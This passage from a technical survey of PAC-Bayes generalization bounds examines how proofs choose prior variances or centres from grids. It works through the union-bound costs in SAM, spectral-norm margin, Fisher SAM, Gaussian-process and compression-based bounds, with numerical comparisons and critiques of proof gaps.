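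The correction is small in the running example because the numerator is already above 800 nats. If the divergence were zero, the same 5.6 nats would raise the gap term from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The correction matters still more with little data. For a network with no training errors on 100 examples, increasing the numerator from 20 to 25 nats raises the coin-form bound from 18% to 22%. Langford and Caruana worked with samples of about this size. The correction also stops being small when the learner chooses many prior parameters instead of one.

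An uncorrected bound is still useful as a benchmark. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* writes out the bound with the exact best λ, labels it invalid and compares the valid methods with it. Dziugaite and Roy used an uncorrected bound to test whether an older kind of bound, based on the size of the network's weights, could explain why their networks predicted well. The older bound contains a constant that the learner must fix before seeing the data. They optimized this constant on the data without a union bound and called the result optimistic, because any properly corrected version would be higher. They reached a negative conclusion because even the optimistic bound became vacuous within the first pass through the training images, before the training error had fallen much below that of guessing.

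## Two generalization proofs that use a prior grid

Many later papers have copied two proofs that use a prior grid. The proof about sharpness-aware minimization, a method of training networks, uses a much finer grid than it needs. The other proof, which bounds a network's error using the norms of its layers, would give a smaller bound with a finer grid.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. SAM tries to minimize the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Because finding the exact maximum would take too long, each step moves a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient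 there, and applies it to the original weights. This needs two gradient computations per step instead of one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, SAM lowered the test error of one network from 2.2% to 1.6%.

A theorem motivates the method. Let w be the vector of k trained weights. For any ρ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1−δ,

R(w) ≤ max R̂(w + ε) + √( [k ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n/k))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + Õ(1)] / (n−1) )

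The maximum is over all perturbations ε of length at most ρ, and Õ(1) stands for terms that grow at most logarithmically. The theorem also assumes that adding Gaussian noise to w does not lower the true error on average.

### The SAM proof line by line

The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ_P² per weight. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on w with variance σ², where σ = ρ/(√k + √(ln n)). (The printed proof first uses ρ as the standard deviation of the noise and switches to the smaller σ near the end, but using σ throughout gives the same result.) The learner knows ρ, k and n, and therefore σ, before training, so only σ_P² remains to be chosen.

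For one fixed prior, Foret and colleagues start from an older version of McAllester's bound:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) )

With x = ‖w‖²/(kσ²), the best prior variance is σ*² = σ²(1 + x), which gives a divergence of (k/2) ln(1 + x). The first step of the proof is to find the range of variances the grid must cover.

The penalty in the theorem is at least √(k ln(1 + x)/(4n)), which exceeds 1 when x is greater than e^(4n/k) − 1. No error rate exceeds 1, so for weights that large the theorem is true whatever the sample. The proof only has to deal with smaller weights, for which

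σ² ≤ σ*² ≤ σ² e^(4n/k)

The lower limit holds because x can't be negative. Both limits depend only on ρ, k and n, so the range is finite and known before training, even though the theorem doesn't restrict w.

The grid consists of the variances

σ_P² = c·exp((1−j)/k) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, with c = σ²(1 + e^(4n/k))

The grid of prior variances starts at c, above the upper limit, and the logarithm of the variance falls by 1/k at each step. The bound for the j-th prior has failure probability 6δ/(π²j²), as in Langford and Caruana's sequence.

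After training, the proof picks the position

j = ⌊1 − k ln(σ*²/c)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. This selects the smallest grid variance that is not below σ*². Since the next variance on the grid is below σ*², the selected one satisfies the sandwich inequality

σ*² ≤ σ_P² ≤ e^(1/k) σ*²

The KL divergence from this prior is ½[kσ*²/σ_P² − k + k ln(σ_P²/σ²)]. By the left half of the sandwich, the first term in the brackets is at most k, so it cancels the −k or does better. By the right half, the logarithm is at most 1/k + ln(σ*²/σ²). Together these give

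KL(Q‖P_j) ≤ ½ + (k/2) ln(1 + x)

which is the divergence at the exact optimum plus half a nat for rounding.

The union term for position j is ln(π²j²/6). Because σ*² is at least σ², the position is at most 1 + k ln(1 + e^(4n/k)). Foret and colleagues replace ln(1 + e^(4n/k)) with the larger and simpler 2 + 4n/k, which makes the position at most about 2k + 4n. (They drop the 1, but there is more than enough slack to cover it.) Multiplying by √(π²/6), or about 1.28, and rounding the coefficients up gives a union term of at most

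2 ln(6n + 3k)

For n = 50,000 and k = 10 million, this is about 34 nats.

The same steps work for a prior centred on the initial weights. In the running example, with 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, they select position 38,391, where the prior variance is 0.05003 instead of the ideal 0.05. The union term is 21.6 nats, and the gap term is 0.2043, compared with 0.2023 for the grid of 156 priors.

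The bound so far applies to a randomized predictor, but the theorem is about the single network w. The proof connects them in two steps. For the training error, a standard tail inequality shows that the noise vector has length at most ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. The average training error under noise is therefore at most the maximum training error within distance ρ of w, plus 1/√n. The proof doubles the square root to cover the extra 1/√n, which multiplies everything under the root by four. The 34 nats therefore become 138 in the final numerator, inside the Õ(1).

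The proof assumes that the true error R(w) is at most the average of R(w + ε) over the noise, and even a very fine grid of priors can't replace this assumption. Foret and colleagues expect it to hold for a trained network but not for every w. It is plausible because training selects w and noise tends to undo that selection, but nobody can check it exactly without knowing the data distribution. The theorem states the assumption for noise with standard deviation ρ, but the proof uses it for σ, which is about 3,000 times smaller for a network with 10 million weights.

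The radius ρ must also be fixed in advance, because the posterior variance and the whole grid depend on it. Foret and colleagues tuned ρ over six values in their experiments, using a tenth of the training images as a validation set. Choosing among six values on the sample used for the bound would require replacing δ with δ/6, which adds 1.8 nats before the final multiplication by four.

### What the SAM theorem gives in numbers

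For 10 million weights, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem's penalty is at least 6.2 percentage points even if every weight is zero. To keep the penalty below 100 percentage points, the weight vector w must be shorter than 0.071ρ, about one-fourteenth the length of the perturbation that SAM applies to it. At ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues recommend as a default, a typical weight could be no larger than about one millionth. No useful network of this size has such small weights, so the bound is vacuous in practice.

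This doesn't count against SAM as a training method, since Foret and colleagues present the theorem as motivation and replace its penalty with an ordinary multiple of ‖w‖² when they train. But SAM's good test results are therefore not evidence that the bound explains them. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the worst perturbation to an average one. The PAC-Bayes part of the proof contains the average loss under Gaussian noise, and the proof replaces this average with the maximum only because the maximum is larger.

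### How coarse the SAM grid could be

The half nat for rounding is a large overestimate. The actual excess from an error of Δ in the log-variance is about kΔ²/4, so with a spacing of 1/k it is at most about 1/(4k). For k = 10 million weights, that is 0.000000025 nats.

The sandwich argument loses so much because it bounds the two terms of the divergence separately. A prior that is slightly too wide reduces the first term by almost exactly as much as it increases the logarithm. Ignoring this cancellation gives a rounding term of kh/2, which is proportional to the spacing h, while the true excess is proportional to h². If kh/2 were correct, the best spacing with these grid weights would be 4/k, so 1/k was a sensible choice for this method of proof. With the exact excess, a spacing of 4/√k is enough, which for 10 million weights is more than 12,000 times coarser than 1/k.

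The grid also starts too high for a large network. With n = 50,000 and k = 10 million, 4n/k is only 0.02, so the best variance lies between σ² and 1.02σ². The grid starts at 2.02σ², so the proof never uses its first 6.8 million priors. Since the grid weights fall like 1/j², the priors that can be selected receive a total of only about 2.5 billionths of δ.

The table compares the proof with some alternatives with smaller union terms for this network. Each union term is the largest possible for weights in the nontrivial range.

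| Grid | Union term, in nats | Rounding term, in nats | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing 1/k, with the proof's estimates | 34.5 | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Spacing 1/k, with exact values | 32.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Spacing 4/√k, same start and type of weights | 13.1 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| 23 equally weighted priors from σ² to 1.02σ² | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Twenty-three priors could therefore replace seven million, but the saving has no practical use here, because even removing the grid's contribution altogether would raise the maximum permitted length of w by less than 0.2%. The bound is vacuous because of its main term, which comes from a prior centred on zero and a posterior with the same tiny amount of noise on every weight.

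### The spectral-norm margin bound

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) sought a bound that depends on the size of a network's weights and not directly on their number. They consider a network with d layers and at most H units in each. Layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_i, and between layers the network applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's inputs have length at most r. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score.

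Their bound uses two norms of each matrix. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also uses a margin γ > 0, fixed in advance. The margin error R̂_γ(w) is the fraction of training examples for which the correct class does not beat every other class by more than γ. With probability at least 1−δ, for every w,

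R(w) ≤ R̂_γ(w) + O( √( [r²d²H ln(dH) Φ(w) + ln(dn/δ)] / (γ²n) ) )

where Φ(w) is the product of all the ‖W_i‖₂² times the sum of the ratios ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂².

Neyshabur and colleagues start the proof by rescaling the layers so that each has the same spectral norm β, the geometric mean of the original norms. They can do this because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network, for example by doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in another, changes neither the output nor Φ(w).

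The next step is to bound how much noise the network can tolerate. If the noise in layer i is a matrix U_i with spectral norm at most β/d, the output changes by at most e·r·β^(d−1) times the sum of the ‖U_i‖₂. If every weight gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then with probability at least ½, ‖U_i‖₂ is at most σ√(2H ln(4dH)) in all layers at once. Choosing σ proportional to γ/β^(d−1) therefore keeps the change in every output below γ/4 with probability at least ½.

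The margin lets the proof return from the noisy network to the original one without SAM's assumption about the true error. Neyshabur and colleagues restrict the posterior to noise that changes every output by less than γ/4, so the difference between two scores changes by less than γ/2. An example that the original network gets wrong therefore still has a margin below γ/2 after the noise, and a training example with a margin above γ keeps one above γ/2. If the unrestricted posterior has KL divergence D from the prior, the restricted one has at most 2(D + 1), because the noise meets the restriction with probability at least 1/2.

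The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same σ as the noise. This is where the grid comes in, because σ depends on β and β depends on the trained weights. The proof replaces β with a nearby value β̃ from a list written down in advance, such that

|β − β̃| ≤ β/d

Raising a number to the power d − 1 multiplies small relative errors by about d − 1, so if β̃ differs from β by at most β/d, then β̃^(d−1) is within a factor of e of β^(d−1). The prior and the noise then both use the σ computed from β̃.

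As in the SAM proof, the bound exceeds 1 when β is very large, in this case when β^d is more than γ√n/(2r). This proof also has a lower limit. If β^d is less than γ/(2r), every score lies between −γ/2 and γ/2, so no example has a margin above γ and R̂_γ(w) is 1. The lower limit also ensures that the noise is small enough for the inequality on the change in output. Between these limits, β varies only by a factor of n^(1/(2d)), and about d·n^(1/(2d)) grid points are enough.

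For d = 10 and n = 50,000, n^(1/(2d)) is 1.72, which gives 17 grid points and a union term of about 2.8 nats. With 100 layers, the union term would be 4.7 nats. Both figures are overestimates, since for ten layers four evenly spaced values of β̃ would cover the range and add 1.4 nats.

Such a coarse grid would make the bound in the SAM proof far too loose. There the posterior variance is fixed and only the prior variance is chosen from the grid, so any mismatch between them adds to the divergence for each of the k weights. In the proof by Neyshabur and colleagues, the two variances are always equal and the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so rounding σ to the grid multiplies the divergence by a factor that does not depend on k.

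However, the divergence can be up to e⁴, or about 55, times what it would be with the exact β. The proof divides σ by e in case β̃ is too low, and σ can be smaller by another factor of e if β̃ is too high. A grid 100 times finer would reduce the factor of 55 to about 1.04 and add only 4.6 nats. The O(·) in the theorem hides such constants, so the coarse grid shortens the proof without changing the theorem, but a finer grid is better for computing the bound.

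The bound would still be far from useful. For ten layers of 100 units, with β on the grid, the constants in the proof give a divergence of at least 180 million nats for any network outside the trivial range, so the bound could fall below 1 only with about three billion training examples. With a very fine grid, this minimum would be about 25 million nats, still far too large for 50,000 examples. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter than theirs. They wanted a formula that shows which properties of a network matter, and they note that a revised bound by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky improves on their own.

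### Later proofs that reuse the grids

*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reuse the SAM grid with the same starting value, spacing and weights. Both papers extend the theorem from losses between 0 and 1 to losses between 0 and a constant L. The extension is modest, because dividing such a loss by L brings it back to the original case.

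*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* also replaces the maximum over neighbouring weights with a measure of curvature. It expands the training loss around w and bounds the average increase under noise by kσ²λ₁/2 plus a third-order term, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The curvature part of the average increase is exactly σ²/2 times the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the theorem supports penalizing the sum at least as much as the largest eigenvalue.

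The grid is correct in both papers, but the surrounding argument contains some slips. Both papers leave out a factor of k when they work out how large the weights must be for the bound to hold trivially, so the proofs skip some weights for which it does not. This is easy to repair because the grid starts high enough to cover those weights too. Both papers also drop a factor of two from the union term on the same line and restore it in the next formula.

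Both proofs have a more serious gap in how they set the temperature in a Catoni-type bound. They start from a bound that holds for each temperature fixed in advance, then choose a temperature that depends on KL(Q‖P), and therefore on the trained weights, without taking a union bound over temperatures. They avoid this same error a few lines later, where they handle the prior variance correctly. Starting from the square-root form would close the gap and add 6.1 nats to the numerator for n = 50,000.

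Nguyen and colleagues also misdescribe their grid when they say that the means of the priors cover the space of possible weights. Every prior in their list has mean zero, and only the variances differ. The error doesn't affect the calculation that follows, which uses the variances. A family whose means do cover the weight space, like the one in *Fisher SAM*, has a much larger union term.

The theorem applies to models fitted on a training set, with the training loss measured on a separate validation set. If fitting produces a single model without using the validation set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a far smaller bound without a grid. A PAC-Bayes bound becomes relevant if the validation set helps to choose the model. This happens in the paper's algorithm, which in practice uses the same data for fitting and validation.

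Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, describe the grid over β as widely accepted in follow-up work and use it for noise that differs between directions in weight space. Their posterior has covariance σ²R, where the matrix R puts less noise in directions to which the output is more sensitive. R needs no correction because it appears only in the posterior, but σ² also appears in the prior and therefore has to come from a grid.

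For the simplest choice of sensitivities, Yi and colleagues state the grid correctly, with the same condition |β − β̃| ≤ β/d. Their formula for σ² at first contains R, which would make the prior depend on the trained weights again. They remove it by replacing R with the identity matrix, which is never smaller, and then rounding β. The resulting bound has H² in place of H ln(dH), which makes the quantity under the square root about 14 times larger for a network with ten layers of 100 units. They describe the bound as tighter for deep networks and looser for wide ones, but at that width it is tighter only with more than e¹⁰⁰/100 layers. Their bounds for more structured networks replace H² with smaller quantities, such as the number of classes, but hold only if the outputs respond to noise in the assumed way.

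Equalizing the layers does not work for residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, because rescaling the weights then changes the predictions. A proof for these networks can instead put the grid on σ², because σ² is the only quantity in the prior that depends on the trained weights.

A direct search over noise scales needs neither a range argument nor rounding. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) compares its flatness measure with an older PAC-Bayes measure that uses the same variance σ² for the prior and the posterior. The search for σ covers fewer than 20,000 predefined values, so the union bound adds at most ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats, which appears in the formula as 10. This use of the union bound is correct as long as the list of values does not depend on the sample.

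*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) uses a union bound for some of the predictor's parameters. Its models have parameters θ and φ, and its version of SAM perturbs only φ. Without noise in θ, the posterior puts all its probability on a single value of θ, so its divergence from any continuous prior over θ would be infinite. The proof therefore assumes that θ lies in a bounded set, covers that set with N points and applies the SAM argument at each point, which adds ln N to the numerator. The bound extends from the nearest point to the actual θ only if the loss changes little between them. With 100 values for each parameter in θ, the union bound adds 4.6 nats per parameter, so this approach suits a short θ much better than the weights of a network.

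## Choosing several prior parameters at once

A grid for a single prior variance adds about 9 nats to the bound of a network with a million weights. A prior with more adjustable parameters can fit the trained network better, but each parameter needs its own list of candidate values. If the prior has G parameters and the learner lists J values for each, the grid contains all J^G combinations. With equal weights, the union term is

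ln(J^G) = G ln J

The number of priors grows exponentially with G, but the union term grows only linearly in G. The search is also easy for Gaussian priors with independent weights, because the KL divergence is a sum over groups of weights and the learner can pick the best variance for each group separately.

### One variance per layer

For each weight i, let s_i = σ_i² + μ_i², where σ_i² is its posterior variance and μ_i is the distance of its trained value from the centre of the prior. The best shared prior variance for a group of weights is the average of s_i over the group. In the running example, with 1,000 weights, this average is 0.05.

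Suppose the network has two layers of 500 weights each, and the average is 0.08 in one and 0.02 in the other. Giving each layer its own prior variance lowers the divergence from 805 to 693 nats, but a second grid of 156 values adds only 5 nats. The gap term falls from 0.202 to 0.189. With layers of this size, separate variances are worthwhile when the two averages differ by more than a factor of about 1.3. With 500,000 weights per layer, a factor of about 1.01 is enough.

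The same holds for deep networks. With 100 layers of 10,000 weights each and variances covering six orders of magnitude, the best grid adds about 6.7 nats per layer, or 670 in total. The saving exceeds this if the averages vary between layers with a standard deviation above about 5%.

### One variance per weight

Let A be the arithmetic mean of s_i over all k weights and M the geometric mean. With the best shared variance, A, the divergence is ½ Σ ln(A/σ_i²). With the best separate variances it is ½ Σ ln(s_i/σ_i²). The difference is

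(k/2) ln(A/M)

This is never negative, because an arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean of the same numbers. But the union term rises from ln J to k ln J, so separate variances lower the bound only if A/M exceeds about J².

A coarse grid is enough for a single weight, because rounding adds at most half a nat when neighbouring variances differ by a factor of 17. Six values then cover six orders of magnitude. Even so, A/M would have to exceed 36 for the grid to help, and rounding raises this threshold further. Trained networks may fall well short of it. If the distances μ_i look like draws from a Gaussian and all the posterior variances are equal, A/M is at most about 3.6, but even a grid of two values needs a ratio above 4.

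Equal grid weights make this criterion stricter than necessary. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 network weights in the running example account for all the movement. Then A/M is 3.4, and separate variances save 619 nats. The prior needs only two variances, 0.01 and 0.41, but choosing between them with equal grid weights adds 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats, which is more than the saving. If the learner instead gives the smaller variance a grid weight of 0.9 and the larger one 0.1 for each network weight, the union term is only 325 nats, and the bound improves. The learner doesn't need to know the proportion in advance, because listing all 1,001 possible numbers of moving weights adds only 6.9 nats. Taking the two variances from a grid adds about 10 more.

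For large networks, the sample size is a tighter constraint. If each of k weights has two equally weighted candidate prior variances, the union term is k ln 2. The square-root bound is vacuous when this term exceeds 2n, which happens once the network has more than about 2.9 weights per training example. LeNet-5 has 431,080 weights, so on 60,000 images the union term alone would be about 299,000 nats, compared with a limit of 120,000. Such a grid would therefore cancel the improvement that Dziugaite and colleagues found when they gave every weight its own invalid prior variance.

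### Length scales in a Gaussian process

The Gaussian processes that Reeb and colleagues trained show how several prior parameters can be worth their union term. Their prior describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs x and x′ vary together:

σ_s² exp( −½ Σ (x_i − x_i′)²/l_i² ), summed over the inputs' coordinates i

Here σ_s² sets the typical size of the function's values, and the length scale l_i is roughly how far coordinate i must change before the function changes much. The simpler version has two hyperparameters, σ_s² and a single length scale shared by all coordinates. The other version has a separate length scale for each coordinate, so a very large length scale can effectively remove an irrelevant coordinate. Each hyperparameter adds 7.1 nats to the union term.

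The next table compares the two versions on three standard data sets, with 12,000 to 39,000 training examples. A prediction counts as an error if it misses the correct value by more than 0.6 standard deviations of the output.

| Data set | Length scales | Hyperparameters | Union term, in nats | KL(Q‖P), in nats | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pol | shared | 2 | 14 | 490 | 0.115 | 0.217 |
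| pol | separate | 27 | 191 | 420 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| kin40k | shared | 2 | 14 | 1,890 | 0.053 | 0.154 |
| kin40k | separate | 9 | 64 | 1,600 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| sarcos | shared | 2 | 14 | 390 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| sarcos | separate | 22 | 156 | 470 | 0.007 | 0.031 |

On pol, 25 extra hyperparameters cut the bound by more than half, mainly because the process fits the data much better. On sarcos, the larger penalty offsets the better fit.

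Reeb and colleagues describe the union term as small compared with the KL divergence, but on the pol dataset it is almost half as large. Without it, the bound would be about 6.5% instead of 8.3%. Rounding the hyperparameters to one decimal place instead of two would have cut the union term by 62 nats and the bound by about half a percentage point, provided the fit stayed the same, as their test on artificial data suggests it would. The grids in that test ranged from 3 to 160,001 values per hyperparameter, so the union term for four hyperparameters ranged from 4.4 to 48 nats. Beyond one decimal place, the training and test errors were both insensitive to the grid.

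The posterior has far more adjustable numbers than the prior. Reeb and colleagues build it on up to 500 "inducing inputs", a small set of points that stand in for the full sample. On pol, 500 such points have 13,000 coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts these coordinates and a noise level, and none of them adds to the union term because the prior doesn't contain them. The tolerance of 0.6 standard deviations, by contrast, defines the loss, so the learner must fix it in advance or add ln E nats to the union term to choose among E listed tolerances.

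### Covering the weight space with prior means

The learner can also choose the centre of the prior from a grid. A short list of centres adds little to the bound. For example, someone who trains from fifty random initializations and keeps the one with the smallest bound can make that bound valid by adding ln 50, or 3.9 nats, as long as the initializations were drawn without using the sample.

Covering every possible centre is harder, because the centre has k coordinates. *Fisher SAM* attempts this in the proof for its variant of sharpness-aware minimization. Its posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w with covariance ρ²F(w)⁻¹, where F(w) is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights move in each direction, so the posterior has less noise in directions where the predictions change more.

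The proof covers the weight space with J ellipsoids of radius r, measured in units set by F at their centres. Each ellipsoid has a prior with the same centre and a matching covariance. After training, the learner uses the prior whose ellipsoid contains w. If F changes by a relative amount of at most ε within each ellipsoid, the divergence from that prior is at most

r²/(2ρ²) + kε

and the union bound adds ln J.

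J is so large because halving r multiplies the number of pieces needed to cover a k-dimensional space by 2^k. A line needs twice as many pieces, a square four times as many and a cube eight times as many. Each halving therefore adds k ln 2 nats to ln J, or 6.9 million nats for ten million weights. With 50,000 training examples, the square-root bound is vacuous once ln J reaches 100,000, so the ellipsoids would have to be almost as large as the weight space itself to give a non-vacuous bound.

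*Fisher SAM* states that ln J is of order k and absorbs it into the final penalty, √(O(k + ln(n/δ))/(n−1)). This is correct if the ratio of the weight space's diameter to r stays fixed as k grows. But if each weight can vary over a fixed interval, the diameter grows like √k, and ln J grows like k ln k unless r grows as well. The paper also calls its penalty asymptotically identical to the one for SAM. But in practice, SAM's penalty shrinks when the trained weights are close to the centre of the prior, while ln J is the same for every network.

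A cover of this kind can't even match a single wide prior in the simplest case, where the posterior has the same variance σ² for every weight. Suppose the trained weights can lie anywhere within a distance D of some fixed point. Comparing volumes shows that covering this region takes at least (D/r)^k balls of radius r, so the union and rounding terms can together reach

k ln(D/r) + r²/(2σ²)

This is smallest at r = σ√k, the typical length of the posterior's noise. If x = D²/(kσ²) is at least 1, the minimum is (k/2)(1 + ln x). A single Gaussian prior centered at the fixed point, with the best variance, has a divergence of at most (k/2) ln(1 + x), which is smaller than this minimum. In the running example, the cover gives 1,193 nats and the single prior gives 805.

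The single prior does better because it is already a mixture of narrow priors with different centres. Drawing a centre from a Gaussian and then adding Gaussian noise gives a wider Gaussian. A mixture never gives a worse bound than a grid with the same weights.

The theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so the posterior's covariance can depend on the trained weights without any correction. *Fisher SAM* introduces the cover because of this dependence. A prior centred on a fixed point, with one variance from a grid, would also give a valid bound, but its divergence would contain an extra term like (k/2) ln(A/M) if the network were much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

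Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference*, extend the cover to the variances. Their method learns a separate noise variance for each weight, and their proof lists candidates for both the prior mean and the prior variance of every weight. The union term is the sum of two parts, each of order k. Suppose the variances lie between 0.001 and 1,000 and the proof matches each to within 10%. The formula in the proof then gives about 5,000 candidate variances per weight, which adds 8.5 nats per weight. Spacing the candidates evenly in the logarithm would require only about 69, or 4.2 nats per weight, which is still far too much for a large network. Langford and Caruana also learned a separate posterior variance for each weight, but they needed a grid for only one prior variance.

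### Prior means from a compressed network

Zhou and colleagues choose the prior mean of every weight and still get a non-vacuous bound. They compress the trained network by setting many weights to zero and rounding the others to a short list of values, called a codebook, and then centre the prior on the compressed network. A network whose description takes b bits gets a grid weight of roughly 2^(−b), so the union term is about b ln 2 nats. This term is small for networks that compress well, just as unequal grid weights helped when few weights had moved.

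For ImageNet they used MobileNet, a network designed to be small. They set 67% of its weights to zero and gave most layers a codebook of 64 values. The compressed network took up 452 KiB, or about 2.57 million nats.

They then reduced this by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and using the mixture prior in place of its single best component. With r codebook values and m remaining weights, the mixture has r^m components, which is far too many to add up directly, but because the weights are independent, the sum factors into a product of m sums of r terms each. Neighbouring codebook values overlap once noise is added, so the mixture saves 102 KiB, or about 580,000 nats, leaving 350 KiB, or 1.99 million nats.

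The resulting bound on the error is 96.5%, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%. If the network may name five classes, the bound is 89%. Both bounds are very loose, since the noisy network's training error was 35% with one guess and 13% with five. For LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues kept 1.5% of the weights. The effective size was 6.23 KiB, or about 35,000 nats, and the error bound was 46%.

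Each layer also has its own prior variance, which they chose by grid search. Each 32-bit variance adds 22.2 nats, so even 100 layers would add only about 0.1% to the 1.99 million nats for ImageNet. For LeNet-5's four layers, the increase is 0.25%. These shares are small partly because the rest of the penalty is so large. If Reeb and colleagues had stored their 27 hyperparameters for pol as 32-bit numbers, the union term would have been 599 nats, more than the KL divergence.

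### Training the prior along with the posterior

In practice, it is convenient to train the prior's parameters by gradient descent and leave the grid to the proof. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, by Xitong Zhang and colleagues, does this for losses with no upper limit, such as the cross-entropy loss normally used to train classifiers. For a prior P_v with parameters v, and a γ fixed in advance, the bound is

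R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P_v) + ln(1/δ))/(γn) + γK(v)

For losses between 0 and 1, K = 1/8 is valid and gives Catoni's bound with λ = γn. In general, K(v) has to satisfy

E_{h∼P_v} E[exp(γ(R(h) − ℓ(h)))] ≤ exp(γ²K(v))

for every γ between two limits γ₁ and γ₂, where ℓ(h) is the loss of h on one random example. Letting K depend on the prior makes it smaller. On CIFAR-10, two earlier bounds for unbounded losses stayed above 5 throughout training, although an untrained network had a loss of only 2.3.

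Zhang and colleagues centre the prior on the initial weights and give it either one variance or one per layer. They minimize the bound over Q, v and γ together. Their theorem justifies this by applying a union bound to a finite set of points, chosen so that every allowed v lies within a distance ε of one of them. The smallest number of points that achieves this is the covering number. Two continuity assumptions extend the result to all other allowed values: a small change in v must cause only a small change in KL(Q‖P_v) and in K(v). For Gaussians, both assumptions hold if the weights and variances stay within fixed limits.

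With G prior variances, the theorem adds a correction of

(G/(γ₁n)) (1 + ln(…))

where the expression inside the logarithm grows with the number of weights and the size of the allowed ranges. Zhang and colleagues treat the logarithm as almost constant and conclude that the correction is small when G is much less than n. But the constant can be large. Take 50 layers, ten million weights with a typical size of 0.05, 50,000 examples and the limits they use in their experiments. The logarithm is then about 48, so the correction is about 0.1 in units of cross-entropy loss. Leaving out the logarithm would give 0.002.

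Part of the excess comes from bounding the change in the KL divergence by a multiple of ε, as the SAM proof does, even though the change is proportional to ε² near the best variance. For the prior variances alone, a grid with the best spacing would add about 8 nats per layer, or 0.016 in total. The proof also mistakenly adds the number of candidate values of v to the number for γ, but a union bound over all pairs requires their product. Correcting this increases the bound only slightly, since it amounts to counting γ as one more prior parameter.

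A larger gap between the theorem and the algorithm is that K(v) depends on the unknown data distribution. Zhang and colleagues estimate K(v) from the training data, but the theorem has no term for the estimation error.

Their experiments measure test accuracy instead of certified bounds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without data augmentation, they compared using one prior variance for the whole network with using one per layer, for five network designs. Using one per layer gave higher accuracy in nine of the ten cases, by up to 1.3 percentage points. Their results roughly matched ordinary training with carefully tuned settings. With ResNet18, for example, layerwise variances reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.9% on CIFAR-100, while stochastic gradient descent reached 89.9% and 64.0%. The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because they tuned its settings on the test images.

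These accuracies are for the single network at the centre of the posterior. If minimizing the bound leaves the training accuracy below 100%, the algorithm runs a second stage that drops the KL term and minimizes only the training loss under the learned noise. The first stage then provides only the noise levels and a starting point, and its bound no longer applies to the final network.

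## Other ways to fit the prior to the data

Choosing the prior's variance from a grid loosens the bound only slightly, but choosing its centre that way loosens the bound a great deal. The centre can instead be fitted to some of the examples, with the bound computed on the rest. Alternatively, the prior can depend on the whole sample if no single example affects it much.

### Training the prior on part of the sample

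The simplest method gives m examples to the prior and computes the bound from the other n − m. The prior is independent of the remaining examples, so the standard bound applies to them. With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

kl(R̂_rest(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ)) / (n−m)

where R̂_rest(Q) is the error on the examples that the prior has not seen. The posterior can still depend on all n examples, so the learner doesn't have to train the final network on less data.

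The drawback is that examples used to fit the prior no longer count towards the divisor in the bound. If half of the 10,000 examples in the running case go to the prior, the divergence has to fall from 805 to below about 399 nats before the bound improves. With the best prior variance, the squared distance from the new centre to the trained weights must then be below about 12, compared with 40 from the initial weights.

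*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* works out when a split can help even a learner who knows the data distribution. Without a split, the expected posterior gives an average divergence of I, the mutual information between the sample and the predictor. If the prior may see m examples, the best one is the average posterior given those examples. The average divergence is then I_m, the information that the other examples add. If the average training error is the same on both parts, the split lowers the average of McAllester's linear bound when

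(I_m + ln(1/δ)) / (n−m) < (I + ln(1/δ)) / n

The examples used to fit the prior must therefore account for more than their share of the information. A randomly chosen part of an independent sample never does on average. If the prior can be any distribution, the gain must come from examples with more influence than the rest, such as those that training processes first.

The paper constructs a case of this kind, with a linear classifier, 100 training examples and 1,000 inputs that are pure noise. The learner goes through the examples once, taking smaller and smaller steps, so the noise in the early examples has the largest effect on the weights. The best prior that uses no data gives a linear bound of about 1.1 on average, which is vacuous. A prior that sees the first 24 examples brings it down to 0.15 or less. (The appendix gives a posterior variance of 4, for which its own formula yields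 only 0.32 without data. A variance of 1 reproduces the vacuous bound.)

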